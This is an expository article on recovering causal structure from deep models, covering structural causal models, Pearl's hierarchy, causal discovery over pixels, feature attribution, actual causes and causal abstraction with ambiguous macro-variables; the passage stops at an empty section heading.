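# Recovering causal structure from deep models when the causal variables are unobserved or ill-defined

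## Causal models and the two kinds of causal structure in question

A causal explanation of a deep learning model identifies the things that change the model's output when they are changed. It requires a set of variables that someone could in principle alter, and a graph showing which of them affect which. Deep models rarely provide either in a usable form. An image classifier works on pixels and a language model on tokens (words or fragments of words), but people usually want explanations in terms of beaks, tumours or topics. Research on this problem draws on causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data, and on interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs.

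A neural network can take a photograph of a bird and return a label such as "sparrow". Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, trained one to sort photographs into nine groups of birds and asked which visible traits affected the label. This task involves two separate causal structures. In the scene, the bird's species affects the colour of its wings, and the wing colour, together with the light and the camera's position, affects the pixels. In the network's computation, the pixels affect the activations of the first layer (the numbers its units produce), those activations affect the next layer's, and so on up to the label.

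The causal structure of the world and that of the network are easy to confuse, because people use the words "species" and "wing colour" for both, but their arrows can point in opposite directions. A sparrow whose wings are dyed red is still a sparrow, since species affects wing colour and not the reverse. The network's label may change, though, because wing colour affects the label through the pixels. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, mention a vision system that fails to recognise a cow on a beach, a setting where its training photographs seldom showed cows. The sand does not affect the animal's species, but it can cause the network to give the wrong label.

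Bird anatomy and the network need separate causal accounts, because even a complete account of one would not explain both why sparrows are brown and which traits the network responds to. Causal relations in the scene still matter to anyone studying the network, because they create correlations among the traits. Suppose the network responds to wing shape, but the researcher's list of candidate traits includes body size and omits wing shape. If the two tend to go together in the photographs, size will correlate with the network's output and seem to influence it. Sani and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. Their graph contains human-annotated traits of the birds and the network's output, and they allow arrows from traits to output but not the reverse, because the network produces its output after the picture is taken.

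### A small worked example

The standard tool for stating such things exactly is the structural causal model (SCM). It consists of variables X₁, …, Xₙ and one assignment for each:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, or parents, and Uᵢ is a noise term covering whatever the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. The sign := indicates that causation runs from right to left, so one cannot rearrange the line like an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects gives the causal graph.

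Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented medical case. Every variable in it is either 0 or 1:

- Natural resistance to a disease: R = 1 with probability 0.25.
- Hypertension: Z := R × U_Z, where U_Z = 1 with probability 0.95.
- Taking a drug: X := Z if U_X = 1, and 1 − Z otherwise, where U_X = 1 with probability 0.9.
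- Survival: Y := R for patients who take the drug. For those who do not, Y := U_Y if they are resistant and 1 − U_Y if they are not, where U_Y = 1 with probability 0.7.

Hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, and in nearly all of them. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest. A treated patient survives only if resistant, while an untreated one survives with probability 0.7 if resistant and 0.3 if not. The causal graph is R → Z → X → Y, plus an arrow R → Y.

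The medical records in this example list hypertension, treatment and survival, but not resistance (R). R is therefore a latent variable, one that affects the data without appearing in them. R is also a confounder of treatment and survival, meaning it causes both. A confounder can make two variables correlate when neither affects the other, and it can distort the correlation when one does.

Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, and among those who did not, 32% did. These are the conditional probabilities P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | X = 0), and they make the drug look very effective. If a health official orders everyone to take the drug, that is an intervention, written do(X = 1). It replaces the assignment for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other assignment unchanged, so it removes the arrow from Z to X. Only resistant patients then survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25.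 Banning the drug gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. On average, the drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points.

The reversal comes from who gets the drug. Nearly three quarters of treated patients have hypertension, and are therefore resistant, against fewer than a quarter of all patients. Someone who knows the graph can correct for this from the records alone, using what Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call covariate adjustment:

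P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(z) P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

Conditioning uses the same two survival rates, 1 and 0.0164, but weights them by how common hypertension is among the treated, P(z | X = 1), even though the question is about everyone.

The correction depends on the graph being right, and such records cannot establish that, however many there are. To show why, Bareinboim and colleagues build a second model by substituting the doctors' prescribing rule into the survival equation, so that survival depends directly on the background factors and no longer on the drug. This model produces the same record for every patient, but in it the drug has no effect on survival.

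### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) matches each level to the kind of information that can answer its questions. The drug example has a question at every level.

| Level | Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
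|---|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y \| x) | How likely is survival for a patient who took the drug? | 0.74 | Passive observation |
| Intervention, P(y \| do(x)) | How likely is survival if everyone must take it? | 0.25 | A randomised experiment, or observation plus enough knowledge of the causal graph |
| Counterfactual, P(y_x \| x′, y′) | How likely is it that a patient who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug? | 0.02 | The structural equations, or some of their properties |

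The counterfactual takes three steps, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to the patient to revise the probabilities of the background factors. Someone who went untreated and died is resistant with probability 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 2%. Action sets X to 1. Prediction then runs the altered model. Since treated patients survive only if they are resistant, the probability that this patient would have survived with treatment is also about 2%. A trial could not measure this probability directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

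Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in almost every SCM, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

Two causal models can predict the same observational and experimental results but disagree about what would have happened to a particular patient without a treatment. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each patient gets the treatment. In the first model, a second flip decides whether the patient recovers, regardless of treatment. In the second model, treated patients recover if the second flip is heads, and untreated patients recover if it is tails. Both models produce identical patient records and identical results in a randomised trial, where half of each group recovers. But if a treated patient died, the first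 model implies that the patient would have died without the treatment too, while the second implies that the patient would certainly have lived.

These levels also apply to explanations of neural networks. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) places most traditional explanation methods at the level of association. That slightly understates what is done by methods that blank out patches of an image and run the network again, since blanking out a patch intervenes on the network's input. But these methods do not intervene on anything in the scene. They can show that the region around the wing matters, but not whether the wing's colour, pattern or shape is responsible.

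### The network as a known causal model

For the computation itself, the shortage of evidence disappears. A trained network is already an SCM. Each unit is a variable, its parents are the units that feed into it, and its assignment is a formula whose weights sit in a file. A toy network with two non-negative inputs, a and b, shows what this amounts to:

- h₁ := max(0, a + b)
- h₂ := max(0, a − b)
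- h₃ := max(0, b − a)
- y := (h₁ − h₂ − h₃) / 2

With inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units take the values 8, 0 and 2, and the output is 3. To perform do(h₃ = 0), we replace the 2 with a 0 and recompute the output, which becomes 4. Anyone with the formulas can do this for any unit and any value. Counterfactuals are just as easy because the network has no noise terms to infer. To find out what would have happened on a particular run, we repeat the run with one thing changed.

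Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts scientists cannot measure or manipulate nearly as precisely. In practice, only people who hold the model's weights have full freedom to intervene. Someone using a commercial model over the internet can usually choose the inputs and read the outputs, but cannot overwrite an activation.

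The toy network returns the smaller of its two inputs, though a reader could easily miss this in the four lines above. It is easier to see with different variables. Let s be the sum of the inputs and g the gap between them. The output is then (s − g) / 2, which is the smaller input. The unit h₁ carries s, but no single unit carries g, which equals h₂ + h₃. Real networks have millions or billions of units, and Geiger and colleagues say that high-level concepts typically correspond to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

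Measuring units one at a time does not solve this problem. One method that Moraffah and colleagues survey sets a neuron to a value α, averages the output over the other inputs, and subtracts a baseline to get the neuron's average causal effect. The same reasoning can be used to measure how much a given filter in a given layer contributes to the predictions. The result is causal, but it describes a filter, and somebody still has to work out what the filter's activity has to do with birds. An explanation also needs a set of variables in which a person can follow the computation, and some assurance that the computation runs through them.

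Having the weights also does not give an experimenter control over the scene. To find out whether wing colour affects the label, the experimenter must change only the wing colour, then run the network on the resulting picture. Running the network is easy, but knowing which pixels to change, and how, requires knowledge of how wings, light and cameras produce photographs. The weights do not contain this knowledge in any readable form. Many questions about a model's behaviour are of this mixed kind, with the cause in the scene and the effect in the computation.

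Suitable variables can be hard to find for three reasons. First, the relevant causes may be unmeasured. Sani and colleagues point out that a set of annotations will generally omit some of the traits that matter, and an omitted trait can confound the annotated ones. Second, the causes may be mixed together in the data. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call an image an entangled view of an underlying causal system, and Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, note that passively observing pixels is not enough to separate the causes. Third, the causes may be poorly defined. A phrase like "change the wing colour" covers many different alterations to the pixels, and the network may respond differently to each.

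## Causal graphs over pixels, tokens and other raw inputs

Researchers can usually recover only part of a causal graph over a model's raw inputs. They can find the arrows from inputs to output by changing one pixel or token, holding the others fixed and checking whether the output changes. The arrows among the inputs and the links between the inputs and meaningful causes are much harder to find, because researchers can't read either from the model's weights.

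### A two-pixel image

Suppose a camera with two pixels photographs a white square on a black table. When the square is on the left, pixel 1 is lit and pixel 2 is dark. When it is on the right, pixel 2 is lit and pixel 1 is dark. Each position occurs half the time. A network learns to output 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". Writing X1 and X2 for the pixels, with 1 meaning lit, at least two rules do this perfectly:

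| Image | X1 | X2 | Y = X1 | Y = 1 − X2 | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Square on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both pixels lit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Both pixels dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Real photographs cannot show which of these rules a network follows, however many are collected, but a single artificial image with both pixels lit can. The network's output on that image shows whether the arrow into the output comes from pixel 1 or pixel 2.

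The relation between the two pixels is harder to determine. In every photograph X2 = 1 − X1, which fits three graphs equally well: pixel 1 affects pixel 2, pixel 2 affects pixel 1, or something else affects both. The third is correct. The square's position affects both pixels, and painting over pixel 1 in a stored photograph leaves pixel 2 unchanged. But the photographs alone can't distinguish the three graphs, and the position is not in the data.

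Causal discovery algorithms infer graphs from patterns of dependence in data. A standard one, the PC algorithm, leaves out the arrow between two variables if they are independent given the values of some other variables. The algorithm relies on two assumptions that pixels violate.

One is causal sufficiency, the absence of latent confounders. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations inevitable, since nobody can observe every variable in the real world. In photographs they are also pervasive, because the position of an object, the light and the camera each affect many pixels, and none of them is an input. Some algorithms don't assume causal sufficiency, but here they could report at most that the two pixels have a hidden common cause. They could not identify it as the position of a square.

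The other assumption is faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if, whenever A and B are independent given C, the variables in C block every path between A and B that could carry a dependence. Faithfulness can fail when a variable's effects along two paths cancel out. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that it can also fail when one variable is an exact function of others.

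*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates this with the chain X → Y → Z, where X completely determines Y. Once X is known, learning Y adds nothing, so Y and Z are independent given X even though Y directly affects Z. The PC algorithm can therefore delete the true arrow from Y to Z. The problem is worse for the two-pixel camera, where either pixel determines the other and the network's output determines both. Every pair among X1, X2 and Y is independent given the third variable, so PC's rule would justify deleting all three arrows, although the variables are perfectly correlated. An implementation that deletes arrows as it goes might keep one, but which one would depend on the order of its tests.

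Some algorithms for data with exact relations between variables run extra tests to detect those relations, while others first remove the determined variables. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) points out that these algorithms still identify only a class of graphs and do not allow for hidden common causes. If two pixels were exactly related, removing the determined variable would mean discarding one of them, with no reason to choose one over the other.

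Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often almost determine each other. Climate scientists face a similar problem with temperatures on a grid. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, argue against treating each grid point as a causal variable. They say that the points are not separate mechanisms and that the graph would depend heavily on the grid's resolution. Causal discovery would also need many independence tests, and mistakes in early tests can cause more mistakes in later ones. The same concerns apply to images. Halving a photograph's width and height leaves a quarter as many variables and so a different graph, even though the scene is the same. A 28-by-28 image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels to test.

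### Interventions that produce impossible images

Lighting both pixels revealed which rule the network followed, but training did not constrain its output for such an image, so two equally accurate networks can give different outputs. For many purposes this difference doesn't matter. Moving the square from left to right changes both pixels and switches both networks' outputs from 1 to 0. The networks respond to the square's position in the same way, even though their pixel graphs differ.

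This problem affects feature attribution, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. One popular method, based on Shapley values from game theory, reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. At each step, it needs values for the inputs not yet revealed. The conditional version draws these values from examples that match the revealed inputs, while the interventional version draws them from the data as a whole, regardless of the revealed inputs.

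The choice can change which inputs get credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with two binary inputs that always match, and the same calculation applies to the camera. When the network that computes Y = X1 receives a photograph of the square on the left, its output is 1 and its average output is ½, leaving a difference of ½ to divide between the pixels. The conditional version gives each pixel ¼, even though the network ignores pixel 2, while the interventional version gives the whole ½ to pixel 1.

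Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version. They distinguish an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm, and the only causal knowledge they need is that the inputs affect the output. But their calculation runs the network on images with both pixels lit or both dark. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both versions, because conditional methods require a further model of how the features are related and interventional methods test the model on inputs unlike its data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They also warn that most attributions are causal only under assumptions about where the data came from, and that researchers rarely state these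 assumptions. Janzing and colleagues' argument avoids most of them for claims about the network alone, but they are needed to infer from an attribution that changing the real feature would change the prediction.

### Attribution as an average causal effect

The average causal effect of a neuron, mentioned earlier, comes from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*. They eliminate the network's hidden layers by substitution and define the attribution of input xᵢ at the value α as

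ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

In the first term, the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline averages that term over all the values xᵢ might take, weighted equally by default. For the camera and the rule Y = X1, lighting pixel 1 has an effect of 1 − ½ = ½, darkening it has an effect of −½, and pixel 2 has no effect at either value.

The formula is easy to compute only if changing one input leaves the distribution of the others alone:

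P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ = α)) = P(xⱼ) for every other input xⱼ

Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs do not affect one another, though they may share hidden causes. For images, they argue that someone with a paintbrush could give part of a picture an odd colour without changing the neighbouring pixels. The assumption seems right for stored images, including the two-pixel ones, and it lets researchers measure each pixel's effect without first discovering the graph among the pixels. The altered images can still be unrealistic, and half of those used to compute each of the camera's averages never occur.

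Running all the training data for every value of every input would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Cov)

Here f is the network, μ is the average input with xᵢ set to α, Cov is the inputs' covariance matrix after the intervention, and ∇²f describes how the network's output curves around μ. Tr, the trace, sums the diagonal entries of the product. With a further shortcut for large inputs, one computation on handwritten digits took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04. The average of varied photographs, though, would be a blur, and the network's behaviour near a blur may be a poor guide to its behaviour on photographs.

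In one of their experiments, the method correctly found that a network ignored an input relevant to its task. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to classify long sequences whose labels depended only on the first three entries. The network was right 98.94% of the time, but their method gave the third entry no credit, even though the labels depended on it. They then replaced each of the three entries with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none, so the network had never learned to use the third entry. Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one, had given that entry positive credit.

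The assumption about inputs fails when a network's outputs become its later inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues encountered this with a network that predicted flight paths, using each prediction as part of the next input. Changing one input then changed the inputs that followed, so averages from the original data no longer applied. They therefore ran the network on every training sequence with the change in place and calculated new averages. A language model has the same loop, since each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. We can draw the graph over those tokens in advance, with an arrow from each token to every later one, but the graph is the same whatever the text is about.

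The assumption can also mislead people who want to know about the world. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) considers a network that predicts income from education, socioeconomic status and job role. In this example, status affects education and job role, and all three affect income. An ordinary network has no connections among its inputs, so changing status in the input leaves education and job role unchanged. The resulting attribution captures the direct effect of status on income but misses its indirect effect through education and job role.

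Reddy and colleagues add connections among the inputs, following a causal graph that the researcher supplies, and train them along with the network. On synthetic data, the average error in the estimated total effects was 0.06, against 0.08 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. On measurements of signalling proteins in cells, the errors were 0.22 and 0.71. The new method did better partly because every method was scored on effects in the world, which the older one was not designed to estimate. Reddy and colleagues also assume no hidden confounders. They had no established graph for a dataset on cars' fuel economy, so they drew one from domain knowledge and asked the language model GPT-3.5 to check the arrows.

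### Inputs that are already causal variables

A causal graph over the inputs makes more sense when each input already stands for something people can reason about, such as an applicant's income or a sensor's temperature reading. Domain knowledge may then supply the graph. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, study this case for yes-or-no inputs. They start from a trained network and an SCM of its inputs, and look for the actual causes of a single prediction. Under the definition they adopt, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

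1. The facts and the outcome both hold in the case at hand.
2. Changing the facts would change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Their running example is a network that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 and rates anyone at 0.5 or above as high risk. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, and scores 0.66. Lowering the expenses reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause of the high-risk rating. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, although removing it changes the rating only if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value. Otherwise, given this applicant's background factors, removing the negative cashflow switches unsecured exposure on, which keeps the rating high.

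The graph can change the explanation. For a second applicant, income alone is an actual cause, because changing it also changes other inputs through the SCM. If the search treats the five inputs as unrelated, it finds no single input that is enough to change the rating and returns three pairs instead.

A brute-force search must try each variable in three roles: changed as part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With n variables that makes up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 23 trillion for 28 variables. The algorithm from Strobel and colleagues avoids checking most of them one by one. It picks a candidate cause and leaves the other variables' roles undecided. It then calculates the range of values each variable could take and uses these to calculate a range that must contain every possible network output. If every output in that range gives the original prediction,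 the algorithm discards all those combinations together. If every output gives a different prediction, it has found a cause. Otherwise it picks one of the undecided variables and tries both holding it at its actual value and letting it follow its equation. It tests small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. Strobel and colleagues prove that this returns every minimal cause and nothing else.

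They tested it on random graphs with a limit of 180 seconds per run and nine runs at each size.

| Variables in the graph | Runs finished, new algorithm | Median time, new algorithm | Runs finished, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 5.8 s | All (median 92 s) |
| 22 | All | 6.7 s | None |
| 28 | All | 34.5 s | None |
| 30 | 67% | 122.3 s | None |
| 32 | 11% | Over the limit | None |
| 34 | None | Over the limit | None |

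On graphs with 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time. Limiting the search to causes with at most eight variables allowed almost every run to finish on graphs with up to 38 variables, and some runs to finish with 56. But only 59% of the minimal causes found without this limit had eight or fewer variables. Even a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, far more than the number of variables in any of these graphs, and nobody could supply the causal graph among those pixels.

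Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that flags households in the United States' food-assistance programme for error reviews. It has 20 yes-or-no inputs, 10 of which follow exactly from the others under the eligibility rules. Such exact relations violate faithfulness, so a standard discovery algorithm could easily get the graph wrong. The researchers instead took the graph from the federal regulations. Treating the inputs as unrelated raised the median number of causes per flagged household from 23 to 50. Of the causes found that way, 14.9% no longer changed the prediction once the researchers recalculated the dependent inputs. That figure comes from only 11 distinct household profiles and a simplified version of the rules. The network was also only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%). Still, the example shows that using a known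 graph can change the explanation of a fixed network.

### Variables missing from the list of inputs

For images and text, the variables people want are usually not among the inputs. Some are shown in an image without being listed as values, such as the position of a square. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general task as constructing a small number of causal variables from a much larger number of pixels. It would be a mistake to draw a causal arrow from the pixels to such a feature. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) points out that pixels constitute an image's features, as atoms constitute a table. It must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect separately, at least to some extent, and nobody can change a feature of an image without changing its pixels. People can sometimes label such features by hand, and other methods try to learn them.

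Other variables were never recorded, perhaps because nobody knew that they mattered. Chalupka and colleagues give an example with two hidden coin flips. One puts a vertical bar in an image and also makes a certain behaviour more likely in whoever sees the image. The other puts in a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, so a network trained to predict it would have reason to use both. But drawing a vertical bar on an image would not affect the behaviour, because it would not change the coin flip. Experiments on the network could show that it uses both bars, but not that only the horizontal bar influences people.

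A variable can also be spread over many inputs. El Niño involves a rise in sea-surface temperatures across the tropical Pacific and a change in the winds, so no single grid point contains it. To study its influence on air pressure over the Atlantic, Ninad and colleagues treat each region as one variable with many components. They warn against replacing a region with its average or dominant pattern, because this would hide effects between weaker patterns. Their approach requires knowing which measurements belong together. This is fairly easy on a map of the Pacific, where the ocean stays in the same grid cells, but a bird's wing can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and angle, so no fixed group of pixels corresponds to it.

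## Variables whose interventions are ambiguous

A macro-variable is a quantity computed from many low-level ones, such as the average temperature of an ocean region or the colour of a wing. Changing it means changing the low-level variables, usually in one of several possible ways. If those ways have different effects, the intervention is ambiguous because changing the macro-variable has no single effect. This problem is separate from confounding, and randomised experiments don't solve it.

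### Total cholesterol and heart disease

Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. To test this, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts that some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective, and a diet can raise the total by raising either one. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used this case in 2004 to illustrate ambiguous interventions.

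Suppose that risk = 2·LDL − HDL. The formula and the numbers below are invented.

| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL only | +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Raises HDL only | 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Raises both equally | +5 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| Raises LDL, lowers HDL | +20 | −10 | +10 | +50 |

If a diet raises total cholesterol by 10 and LDL by d, it changes HDL by 10 − d and risk by 3d − 10. The change in risk could therefore be any number, depending on d. Each experiment can correctly measure the effect of its own diet, but it would be wrong to treat the results as measurements of a single effect of total cholesterol.

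Even an intervention on a simple measurement can be ambiguous. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, consider a model that includes the reading of a room thermometer. Someone could set the reading by holding a lighter next to the thermometer or by taping down the needle. A causal model usually represents both interventions as do(T = t).

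### The consistency condition

Rubenstein and colleagues define when a high-level causal model correctly summarises a low-level one. They begin with a list of permitted low-level interventions and two translations. The first, τ, computes the high-level variables from the low-level ones, in this case by adding LDL and HDL. The second, ω, turns each permitted low-level intervention i into a high-level one. The models are consistent if, for every permitted i,

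P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

where X stands for the low-level variables and Y for the high-level ones. The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed model and then summarising what happens. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and running only the simple model.

ω must meet two further requirements. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must also equal or extend the other's. Suppose two causes always cancel, so that their sum is zero. Without the second requirement, a high-level model could match all the probabilities while treating the untouched system as one where somebody had set the sum to zero.

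A relation like this, in which interventions on a simple model match interventions on a detailed one, is called a causal abstraction. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter definition in 2019, under which τ determines ω, so the modeller can't separately choose a convenient translation of the interventions.

Total cholesterol fails the consistency condition if all diets are permitted. Two diets that bring the total to the same level count as the same high-level intervention, so the high-level model gives them one distribution of risk, but the diets produce two different distributions. Rubenstein and colleagues contrast this with heating a gas, where someone can reason directly about temperature and pressure without tracking the roughly 10²² particles in each litre.

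Whether a variable is ambiguous depends on which interventions are permitted. If all the permitted diets that raise total cholesterol have the same effects on LDL and HDL, the ambiguity disappears, but adding one diet with different effects can bring it back. Weichwald and Peters (2020) argue in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* that if a causal model doesn't generalise across environments, it may include variables that aren't causes, or its variables may be too coarse or too fine. The conflicting diet studies fit the second explanation.

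Exact consistency is rare, so Rischel and Weichwald measure a simplified model's error. The modeller must state how people carry out each high-level intervention at the low level, if necessary by assigning probabilities to several methods. For example, the error for total cholesterol is smaller when people change it through a narrow range of diets than through a wide range.

Rischel and Weichwald warn that small errors from successive simplifications of a model can add up to a large one if the error measure is badly chosen. In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and a modeller removes first one influence and then the other. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined simplification has an error of 1.52. With both machines at their highest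 setting, the chance of a temperature above 1 on the example's scale is 39% in the original model and 0.01% in the final one. Rischel and Weichwald's own measure guarantees that the combined error is never more than the sum of the separate ones, and here the errors are 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall.

### When a total has one effect

For a linear model, it is possible to work out exactly when a macro-variable has a single effect. Let the total be T = X₁ + … + Xₙ and the outcome be Y = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + U, where U is noise. An intervention that changes each Xᵢ by sᵢ has these effects:

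- Change in T = s₁ + … + sₙ
- Change in Y = β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ

For T to have a single effect b per unit, the change in Y must equal b times the change in T for every permitted set of changes to the components. If all changes are permitted, we can change Xᵢ alone by one unit, which changes T by 1 and Y by βᵢ, so every βᵢ must equal b. LDL and HDL have effects of 2 and −1, so their total has no single effect.

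The other possibility is to permit only interventions that divide the change in the total among the components in the same fixed shares p₁, …, pₙ, which add up to 1. Then b = p₁β₁ + … + pₙβₙ, a weighted average of the component effects. The effect of total cholesterol therefore depends on how a type of diet divides the rise between LDL and HDL. If they always rise equally, each extra unit of total cholesterol adds 0.5 to the risk. If LDL accounts for 80% of the rise, each unit adds 1.4, and if it accounts for a third, the total has no effect.

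Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a theorem of this kind about averages over areas on a map, such as census tracts. Each area contains units with weights wᵢ, and each unit's outcome depends only on its own input, with effect βᵢ. Setting the area's average input has a unique effect on its average outcome exactly when some number b satisfies

Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted set of changes s. The proof is short and correct. Two interventions that produce the same average input differ by changes for which Σ wᵢsᵢ = 0. They have the same effect only if Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ is also 0. A linear function that is zero wherever another one is zero must be a multiple of it, and b is that multiple. With equal weights this is the condition derived above. In Huang's example, two equally weighted units have effects of 2 and 0. Lowering the average input by 1 lowers the average outcome by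 1 if both units change equally, by 2 if only the first changes and by 0 if only the second does.

The theorem assumes that people can scale and combine the permitted changes freely, which a short list of diets may not allow. If the only options are to keep the current diet, raise LDL by 10 or raise HDL by 20, no two give the same total, so the total determines the risk even though no single b fits. Huang also excludes effects of one unit on another. Rubenstein and colleagues allow each low-level cause to affect several low-level outcomes, and show that averages are consistent if every cause has the same summed effect. For instance, one cause might add 3 to the first outcome and nothing to the second, while another adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second.

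The same calculation applies approximately to small changes in a photograph, where βᵢ is the sensitivity of a network's output to pixel i. Changing a wing's average brightness by a given amount has the same effect however the pixels are edited only if the network is equally sensitive to every pixel of the wing, which is very unlikely. If the only permitted edit brightens all those pixels equally, the effect is well defined, but only for that edit.

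### Building a macro-variable from its effects

Another approach is to construct a macro-variable whose interventions can't be ambiguous. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka and colleagues put two images i and j in the same group if showing either one has the same effect on a behaviour T:

P(T | do(I = i)) = P(T | do(I = j))

The macro-variable records which group an image belongs to. Someone can set it by showing any image from the group, because the choice of image within the group doesn't affect the behaviour. Applied to the invented cholesterol formula, this method would group blood profiles by their value of 2·LDL − HDL, replacing total cholesterol with a different variable.

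Nobody can test every possible image experimentally, so Chalupka and colleagues start with observational data. They group images that predict the same probability of the behaviour T, so images i and j belong together when P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). They prove that, apart from rare coincidences, images in the same group also have the same causal effect on T. One experiment per group is therefore enough to find out which groups to merge.

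In their example of the vertical and horizontal bars, suppose the two bars predict the behaviour to slightly different degrees. The images then fall into four predictive groups: those with neither bar, only the vertical one, only the horizontal one, or both. Four experiments show that only the horizontal bar has an effect, so the four groups merge into two. If the two bars predicted the behaviour equally well, images with only a vertical bar would share a group with images that have only a horizontal bar, despite their different effects. The theorem excludes coincidences like this.

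The method is less helpful for explaining an ordinary classifier. A classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so two images have the same effect exactly when they get the same output. The method therefore groups images by label, such as "sparrow" or "gull". These groups are unambiguous, but they only restate the output. To explain the classifier in terms of wings and beaks, we need a further reason to prefer those variables.

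Frederick Eberhardt argued in 2016 that even data from interventions can fail to determine the choice of variables. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, generalise one of his main points, that different causal models can seem to describe the same system equally well. In one of their examples, two binary variables, A and B, agree 60% of the time. Two of the four available actions fix B at 0 or 1, after which A still agrees with B 60% of the time. The other two fix A, after which B is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

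The graphs B → A and A → B both fit the data, although B → A is the more obvious explanation. A → B fits if each action intervenes on both variables at once. For example, the action that fixes B at 1 might also separately make A equal to 1 with probability 0.6. Choosing between the graphs therefore requires an assumption about what the actions do. More generally, Jørgensen and colleagues show that for any choice of variables whose distribution changes under every action, some causal model reproduces all the results.

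### Which actions count as interventions

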